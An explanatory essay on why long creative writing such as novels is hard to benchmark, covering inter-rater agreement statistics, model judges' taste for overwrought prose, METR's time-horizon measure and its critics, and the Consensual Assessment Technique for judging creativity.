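# Measuring AI progress on novels, screenplays and other long creative work

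## Why a novel has no answer key

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, can write almost any kind of text, from computer code to fiction. Researchers track their progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Scoring is simplest for verifiable tasks, where a fixed procedure can check the result, such as running a test suite or checking a proof. These checks rely on a ground truth, a standard independent of anyone's opinion that makes an output right or wrong. There is no ground truth for the quality of a novel or screenplay, so people, or programs that stand in for them, have to judge it, and competent judges disagree.

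Fiction is a common use of these systems. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found fiction generation in more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers. Heavy users dominated this activity.

If a model writes code to sort a list of names, a tester can run it on a hundred lists and compare each output with the correct order. Another tester who dislikes the code's style will get the same result. Critics disagreed, however, about Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*. It won the 2014 Pulitzer Prize for fiction, and the prize citation praises its "exquisitely drawn characters" (The Pulitzer Prizes, *The Goldfinch, by Donna Tartt (Little, Brown)*). Michiko Kakutani of the *New York Times* called it "Dickensian" (HuffPost, *Why You Absolutely Should Read 'The Goldfinch'*). James Wood wrote in the *New Yorker* that its tone, language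 and story "belong in children's literature" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Donna Tartt's 'The Goldfinch' is the newest bestseller to weather backlash*). At Complete Review, a site that collects book reviews, the novel's grades range from A+ for the *LA Times* to D for the *Observer*. These critics all read the same book, and no further fact about it would settle their disagreement.

### The parts a check can reach

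Some properties of a long story have right answers, such as the number of words, which a program can count. Continuity is harder to check but is still a matter of fact. If a character's sister dies in chapter three and makes a phone call in chapter nine, anyone can compare the two passages and see the contradiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model reads each story and lists contradictions in categories such as characterisation, timeline and world-building, citing the conflicting passages as evidence. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

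That procedure is less reliable for book-length text. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), when a model reads an entire story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story does, because it cannot list them all. A long book therefore looks more consistent than it is. The paper's remedy is to keep each evaluated passage close to the original length, but a judge that reads only one passage can miss contradictions between distant chapters.

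Readers can also check whether a story follows its brief. If the client asked for a first-person narrator and a scene in a lighthouse, it is easy to see whether the story has them. Researchers usually judge this separately from quality, which makes sense because a story can meet every requirement and still bore its reader. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), human reviewers saw a checklist of requirements beside each pair of stories, and in one part of the study they gave separate verdicts on constraint following and on the writing as a whole. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), for which creative professionals rated AI output, also separates adherence to the prompt from taste.

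### Voice, originality and the ending

N-gram novelty is a count of how many of a text's word sequences never occur in a model's training data. A program can compute it, but it is an unreliable measure of originality because unusual wording is often just odd. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared n-gram novelty with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. The two were positively correlated, but about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative by the writers.

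A better program might close that gap. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how far better measures could go. They gathered 317 million real judgments on 2.8 million texts, from upvotes on stories to decisions on code, and built three predictors of those judgments. The first used only programs that compute something from the text. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model applied. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and their judgments.

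In a test of predicting upvotes on short stories in a Reddit writing forum, 144 criteria scored .665, where .5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the team estimated that more criteria would add almost nothing. The model that learned from the texts scored .79, though this fell towards .73 as the researchers removed signals unrelated to quality. The criteria missed something in the stories that moved readers. The size of this gap depends on who judges, and it disappeared for expert-chosen lists of the best stories. Code has a similar problem, since a maintainer deciding whether to accept a change cares about more than tests. But the most useful programs for code checked whether failing tests now passed, which is close to what the maintainer wants, while those for stories measured things like paragraphing and the density of verbs.

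Voice is an even harder case. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a criterion and a second model work out the criterion from the labels alone. A criterion passed if the second model's version produced the same labels on new texts, which showed that it could be put into words. Of 1,270 criteria, 321 already passed, including the mechanics of set-up and punchline. Another 884, including the coherence of an invented world, were still improving as models grew more capable. The remaining 65 levelled off below the threshold. "Comic voice" was one of them, and many of the others also depended on who was writing and for whom. However, the researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and in 76% of those, people agreed moderately or well.

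An ending combines these difficulties. A model can detect that a story ends with a surprise, but whether the surprise feels earned after four hundred pages depends on what the reader remembers, expects and cares about by then. Two attentive readers may differ on all three.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

Without a ground truth, a researcher can still check a set of judgments for reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same works agree. Validity is how well the score measures what its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea of validity to psychology, where researchers measure abstractions such as personality through noisy questionnaires. Averaging many measurements reduces the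 noise but doesn't correct for measuring the wrong thing. AI research has been careless about validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, found that key concepts were often poorly defined.

In 1977 the freelance writer Chuck Ross retyped *Steps*, the Jerzy Kosinski novel that had won the National Book Award in 1969, and sent it out under another name. According to Time's *Books* column, all 14 publishers and 13 literary agents turned it down, including Random House, which had published the novel. One agent declined to read unsolicited fiction, another had no record of the manuscript, and a third doubted that it was "a good commercial bet". The refusals agreed almost perfectly, but they reflected an unknown author's chances with a mailed manuscript more than the quality of the prose. They were errors of taste only if the award jury was right about the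 novel.

In a clearer case, Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich gave OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain, followed by increasingly overwrought versions. He asked them to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the models consistently preferred the pseudo-literary versions and gave high marks to a sentence in which an "eschaton" pools "in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Repeating the test did not correct this consistent error.

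### What 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 mean

Researchers report inter-rater agreement with a few standard coefficients, all of which equal 1 when judges agree perfectly. Kappa suits verdicts such as accept or reject. It takes the share of cases on which two readers agree, subtracts the share on which they would agree by luck, and divides by the most they could have gained over luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

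If two readers each accept half of all manuscripts, they would agree on half of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 60%, kappa is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of readers, to missing ratings and to graded scales, where scores of 3 and 4 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. It falls below zero when readers disagree more than they would by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical scores and is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the works rather than from differences between readers or noise.

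The table shows what these values mean for two readers. The middle columns use kappa, and the last column uses the ICC and assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Coefficient | Each accepts half: same verdict | Each accepts one in ten: second reader accepts what the first accepted | Both put two manuscripts in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (luck) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28% | 56% |
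| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 80% |

At an agreement of 0.2, an author whose manuscript one selective reader loves should still expect the next such reader to refuse it. Reviewers for scientific journals agree at near this level. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of .17 and a mean ICC of .34. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports a kappa of 0.11 for 2,264 manuscripts at one journal. In *LitSeg* (2026), two experts who rated how well a program had cut books into passages reached a value near 0.5. Values around 0.8 usually come from narrower questions. For example, trained coders marking parody in television scenes reached an alpha of .82, in a study that Spangher and colleagues cite in their work on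 articulation.

Two cautions apply to such figures. First, kappa falls when one verdict is rare. If readers each reject nine manuscripts in ten, they agree by chance 82% of the time, so even 86% agreement yields a kappa of only about 0.2. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for other coefficients, which make peer review look considerably more reliable. Second, some studies report the reliability of several readers' average rating, which is always higher than that of a single reader. *CLIN* (2026) gives an ICC of about 0.40 for originality in short Persian literary texts, but that is for the mean of five annotators. The standard conversion puts one annotator at roughly 0.12, and raising the average to 0.8 would take about 31 annotators. It is much harder to get that many people to read a novel than a single page.

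High agreement coefficients would not establish validity either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal texts, three model judges (language models that score texts in place of human readers) agreed with one another on comprehensiveness at an alpha of 0.41, against 0.09 for the human annotators. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. Some of that weakness must come from the humans, since an average of three people who barely agree is unreliable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) rules out that explanation in another setting, where two human panels rated the same 1,600 summaries and each panel's pooled ratings were reliable. One model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so a claim that a model judge "agrees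 with humans" means little without saying which humans.

### Scores and comparisons

In an absolute rating, a judge scores a work on its own, giving it seven out of ten for prose, for example. In a pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better of two works. Two readers can choose the same winner even if one never scores above six and the other never scores below it. *Comparative Separation* (2026) credits the psychologist Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with establishing that people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed more in comparisons than in scores in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

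One problem with scores is that experts hold different but fairly steady standards. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had specialists score about 300 product ideas on a shared rubric, and alpha, a measure of agreement, was often near zero. A model given examples of one specialist's past scores predicted that specialist's scores better than a model given examples from the others. The specialists agreed more on which ideas belonged in their top half, though random choices would already overlap by about a third on the measure used.

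To turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each work a strength *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). The formula uses only the difference between strengths, so adding ten to every strength changes nothing. Researchers therefore can't tell from the ranking whether the winner is a good novel or the less bad of two poor ones. They also can't use it to compare works from a 2024 contest with works from a 2026 contest, unless the judges in both years also read some of the same fixed texts, known as anchor works.

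### The consequence for forecasts

Forecasts extend measured trends, and the trends people extend most often come from verifiable tasks. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. A software trend alone cannot show whether models are improving at fiction faster or more slowly than at code.

Progress in mathematics and code may not carry over to creative writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check. Expert writing has no such check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that skill at maths and code rose by nearly the same amount whether the reward came from a checker or from a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicted human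 preference. Open-ended answers kept improving with the reward model but plateaued with the checker. The models were small and the tasks were single chat replies rather than long works such as screenplays, so the result supports caution about extrapolation more than any particular rate of progress.

Without an answer key, developers who want better fiction from their models need a judge of fiction to train against, and a flaw in that judge passes into the writing. The Star reported that Heilig had the same worry about the preference for nonsense. He said it could persist from one generation to the next because companies use models to assess other models during development. If the same kind of judge also graded the benchmark, scores would rise while the prose got worse.

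## METR's time horizon and the tasks behind it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to get around a common problem with benchmarks. Models soon score close to 100% on any given benchmark, and a test hard enough for the newest model is useless for a 2019 model that fails every item. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed comparing old and new models by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

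The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of running results, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

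The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a numerical score, such as how much faster a piece of software runs, and METR counts an attempt as a pass if its score reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

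P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model for comparing two novels, with the task replacing one of the novels. Because it uses logarithms, the chance of success depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so going from one hour to two lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount as going from ten hours to 20.

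Suppose a model passes 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The curve through those points crosses 50% at two hours and has a slope (β) of 0.6. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR's follow-up to the original paper, gives 0.6 as the average slope for METR's software tasks.

| Time a person needs | Model's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
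| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The curve puts this model's 99% horizon at 36 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a later post for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

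The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, so a task's length predicts a model's average success much better than its success on any single task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a working week

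The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

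To time these tasks, professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which METR had no human times.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Growth looked faster from 2024 on, with a doubling about every four months, and news reports often present that figure as the trend for the whole period.

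As models improved, the measurements became less certain because the suite had few tasks that were too hard for the best models. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then had.

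METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November 2026 and presented new evaluations of public models, including some tasks far longer than any in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the 110-minute figure from 2025.

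A novel lacks most of what makes METR's time-horizon scale work for software tasks, so extending the trend to books is unreliable. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would pass 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time writing, in 17 months, but this calculation treats a novel as another task in the software suite.

### A novel on the same scale

METR's tasks all have a pass mark that a program can apply, but a novel has none. Acceptance by a publisher could be a substitute, but it would measure other things too, as the publishers who turned down the retyped *Steps* showed. METR uses the pass mark both to score the model's attempts and to decide which human attempts count towards the length of the task. Without a pass mark, a tester cannot say how long a good novel takes to write, because nobody has sorted the good ones from the failures.

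A time horizon also requires human completion time to track difficulty. Dostoevsky dictated *The Gambler* in under four weeks to meet a contract. Donna Tartt spent about a decade on *The Goldfinch*, roughly 130 times as long, but that difference doesn't show which book is better. It is also unclear when to start counting. Jack Kerouac typed a draft of *On the Road* in three weeks in 1951, but he had been filling notebooks for years before, and the novel wasn't published until 1957. METR can average its times because several people attempt the same task, whereas Dostoevsky and Tartt were writing different books.

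METR has encountered a milder form of this problem in software. When it timed people on real fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times predicted, but lower than the maintainers' times predicted. The measured length of a task therefore depends on how much the worker already knows. Novelists are more like the maintainers, since they already know much of what they need to about the book when they start a chapter.

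The parts of a task must also depend on each other. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. A novel meets this condition fairly well. If the novelist changes the murderer in chapter 20, the clues in chapter three have to change too. But a program can prompt a model for 40 chapters one after another from an outline and produce a text as long as a novel without the hard part, keeping the chapters consistent, having been done, so word count is not a reliable measure of length in METR's sense.

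Novels also fail differently from long software tasks. METR's follow-up suggests that human time predicts difficulty where a longer task means more steps and success depends on all of them, an observation the philosopher Toby Ord has also made. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time. Software often behaves like this because one bad line can stop a program from running, but readers forgive a dull chapter in a novel. A novel can also be lifeless without containing any identifiable mistake, and a count of correct steps would miss that.

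### Where length stops predicting success

METR has tested its method in other domains, but never on fiction. Its follow-up applied the same curve to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, close to the software result. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. One such benchmark's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But these horizons were growing at about the same rate as the software ones, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling in about 20 months.

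The estimates are noisy, and some rest on guesses about how long the tasks take people, but they do show that a single horizon for "AI" makes little sense. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a working week in software and a few minutes in some other kind of work.

In two cases METR judged that a time horizon was not worth computing. One was answering questions about videos. Models did only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones, probably because a question about an hour of film doesn't need many more steps than a question about a minute of it. The other was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. A job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though price should be a fair stand-in for the hours a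 job takes. METR found this surprising and has no explanation for it. If price doesn't measure the difficulty of programming jobs, there is little reason to trust a novelist's advance as a measure of how hard a book is to write.

METR leaves out a benchmark when β, the slope relating success to task length, is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because a low slope makes the time horizon too sensitive to small changes in success rate. If a model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 55% to 60%, its horizon rises from about 1.3 hours to 1.6 with the usual slope of 0.6, but from four hours to nearly 17 with a slope of 0.1. A few lucky passes can then look like a large gain in capability. Fiction could easily have a slope that low, since the time it takes to write a book is such a poor guide to the result.

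### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than most work, so they tried to measure the effect. They scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the model is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

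That finding is useful for software, and people who expect progress to spread can fairly cite it. But every task in the comparison, including the messiest, was scored automatically, so the analysis cannot show what happens on tasks without verifiable answers.

METR also reports on its results page that performance drops substantially when people judge a model's work as a whole, as they must with a novel, instead of running tests on it.

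### The critics and METR's replies

Many complaints about the time horizon concern its precision, and METR accepts most of them. It published a figure of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The author who answered critics for METR admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, but argued that the slope of the trend matters more than any single point, because an error that makes every model look twice as capable leaves the doubling time unchanged.

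An outside check mostly supports this. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested for lack of data.

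Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In data from 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, but it climbed steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR had already said that a more flexible curve would be better but that its task suite was too small to fit one. The finding matters for extending the trend because a steady rate of doubling partly reflects which tasks are in the suite.

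A more damaging complaint is that the suite resembles the tasks AI companies train their models on. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay written before the suite grew, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so success on one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, both of which the companies train for. METR's author largely agreed. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark that doesn't overstate the models' abilities would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

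*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, another critical essay, interprets the project as a hoped-for "omnibenchmark", one unit for any model on any task. METR claims less. It states on its results page that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours, and the 2025 paper describes the horizon as relative to a domain, a set of tasks and a group of people. The broader interpretation comes more from how others use the chart than from METR's statements.

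Extrapolating the trend has predicted later time horizons well, though it has tended to underestimate growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November. In January, Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is close to 40 hours, but it comes from a different task suite.

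### Whether progress carries over

For fiction, the precision of the horizon matters less than the dispute about what makes it grow. On one view, the horizon measures only the kind of progress produced by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not directly make models better at writing a chapter of a novel. If so, the software trend could continue for years while AI-written fiction barely improved.

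Results on creativity tests fit this view. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard tests. One asks for words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and the other asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They found no evidence that scores had risen over the previous 18 to 24 months. Software time horizons, if they doubled every seven months, would have grown six- to elevenfold in that time. The models are unlikely to have reached the test's ceiling, at least on object uses, where they beat the average person but only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers.

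The study is limited evidence about novels. Its models date from early 2025 or before, and the same model given the same prompt could produce anything from below-average to original answers, which makes a modest gain hard to detect. The tests also take minutes and reward single ideas, such as uses for a brick, so a high score doesn't show that someone can work out how to end a book.

Data from inside AI companies suggest the same for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of models. According to Faisal's summary, the horizons on this work at 80% success were an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam's projections for the same models, based on benchmark scores, were 33 and 41 times longer. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than such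 projections implied, which suggests that the two differ in growth rate as well as length.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam's longer figures are converted from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured directly by METR. Real workloads may also include tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam's post addresses. METR's author noted that if 2% of the tasks in a suite are broken, every model's 99% horizon is zero. By the same logic, a workload in which a fifth of the tasks are impossible has no 80% horizon.

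The opposing view is that people often call a task "unverifiable" when models just can't do it well yet. While models are weak at a task, they fail in ways no test was built to catch, and the task seems to depend on special human judgment. Once they improve, experts begin to say they would use the results. Better models may also be better judges, which would provide a training reward even where no checker exists, although reward models for fiction have their own problems. The evidence for this view is that weak areas have tended to follow the same path later. Models' time horizon on computer use was about 50 times shorter than on software but had a similar doubling time, and models improved as fast on messier software tasks as on tidier ones.

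Those cases all had answer keys, so METR's November 2026 update is a better test because it included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result matters for fiction because a model that misjudges arguments is a doubtful choice to reward other models for writing them, and stories are no easier to judge.

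But the models' evaluation designs had improved from a year earlier, when all were "clearly below the bar". By November, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that training on checkable tasks improves nothing else. The progress looks small next to the software time horizon, which grew about tenfold in the same year, but nobody knows how to compare a step between two verbal grades with a number of doublings.

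The extreme form of the first view looks wrong, and supporters of the second have not shown that judgment improves at anything like the pace of code. Settling the matter would require testing several generations of models on the same judgment tasks and scoring them by the same standards. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The difficulty is greater for long fiction, because METR's researchers at least know what they want from an evaluation and can say when they have it.

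## Judging creativity by panel: the Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists were scoring stories and poems without an answer key decades before language models could write them. Their best-known method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges rate the same works independently, and a researcher pools the ratings. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the method, quotes Amabile's definition that a product is creative to the degree that "appropriate observers independently agree" it is. By appropriate observers, she meant people who know the kind of work being judged, such as artists for collages.

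Under Amabile's definition, a product is creative if judges agree that it is, whereas most tests would treat their agreement only as evidence of creativity. She used this definition only for measurement. She kept a more ordinary one for theory, in which a creative product is a new and suitable response to an open-ended task.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller set out the procedure in *Consensual Assessment* (2011). Judges must know the field well enough to have formed their own sense of what is good in it. They work alone and receive no rubric, because agreement among judges whom a researcher has trained to agree is weak evidence about the works. Each judge sees the works in a different random order, since a shared order could itself create agreement, for example if everyone grew tired at the same point.

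Judges also rate the works against one another rather than against the best in the field. Most participants in these studies are ordinary people, and their collages would all score near the bottom if compared with Picasso's work. When researchers try a new kind of task, they also ask for separate ratings of technical skill and, where it makes sense, beauty, to check that judges aren't just calling neat work creative.

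The method suited Amabile because she wanted to know how people's surroundings affect their creativity. Designers of creativity tests in the 1970s treated creativity as a lasting trait, like IQ, and built the tests to bring out differences between individuals. A typical test asked for unusual uses for a brick, much like the one Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave to language models. Such tests had other weaknesses. People scored higher if the tester told them that creative answers would be valued. Psychologists had validated many of the leading tests against one another, and the supposedly objective scoring often followed the test-maker's own idea of creativity.

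Pooled expert opinion avoids some of these problems. It applies to real products, doesn't depend on any theory of creativity and resembles how prize juries work. Researchers have since used the technique on many kinds of work, including poems, music and engineering designs, and some call it the "gold standard" of creativity assessment.

### Ten poets and 205 poems

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested the method on very short poems. They gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a science-fiction haiku with three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets then rated every poem for creativity on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers asked them to read the whole set twice, first sorting the poems into low, medium and high, then scoring them with roughly as many poems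 at each of the six levels. The poets did not discuss or explain their ratings.

The poets' ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. Creativity researchers usually report this statistic. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it measures the reliability of the panel's average rating. A value of 0.83 means that if another ten poets of the same kind rated the same poems, the two panels' averages should correlate at about 0.83. Kaufman and colleagues consider anything above 0.80 good.

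The figure for a single poet is much lower. To find it, suppose that each rating has a part that all the poets share and a part that is private to one poet. If the shared part makes up a proportion *r* of the variation in one poet's ratings, the private part makes up 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* poets leaves the shared part alone but shrinks the private part to (1 − *r*)/*k*, because the private parts partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the total, which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

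reliability of *k* judges = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

The ten poets' alpha of 0.832 gives *r* = 0.832 / (10 − 9 × 0.832), or about 0.33. Three poets would have a reliability of about 0.6, and it would take 19 to reach 0.90. The table shows the same calculation for the poets, the 106 students who rated the same poems, and ten writers who rated short stories in a later study.

| Number of judges | Poets rating poems | Students rating poems | Writers rating stories |
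|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 106 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A reliability of 0.33 for one judge means that any two poets' ratings have an expected correlation of 0.33. If ratings follow a bell curve, two poets will put a random pair of poems in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two panels of ten poets would agree on the order about 81% of the time.

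A high alpha can therefore occur even when individual judges agree only weakly. The students' alpha was 0.94 and the poets' was 0.83, but there were ten times as many students, and pairs of students agreed far less than pairs of poets did. With enough judges, even slight agreement can produce a high alpha. For example, 100 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.1 would reach 0.92. That is a fair measure of how reliable their average rating is, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the judges agreed with one another.

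Alpha also doesn't reflect differences in how severely judges score. Cseh and Jeffries point out that if one judge always scores two points higher than another, the two are perfectly consistent even though they never give the same score. This doesn't matter when a researcher only wants to rank the works, but it would matter if a score of 5 were supposed to mean "publishable".

### Students against experts

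Experts are expensive and busy, so creativity researchers would like to use students instead. For the poems this failed badly. The students' average ratings correlated with the poets' at only 0.22, which means that the two groups would put a random pair of poems in the same order about 57% of the time. The students were also more generous, with an average of 4.47 to the poets' 3.09. (The comparison of averages is shaky, because the highest student average in the paper is 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6.)

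Noise in the ratings can't explain the low correlation. The standard correction for noise, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities, raises it only from 0.22 to about 0.24. Even with unlimited numbers of poets and students, then, the two groups would still disagree about which poems were creative. The students did share a standard, though a weak one, but it differed from the poets'.

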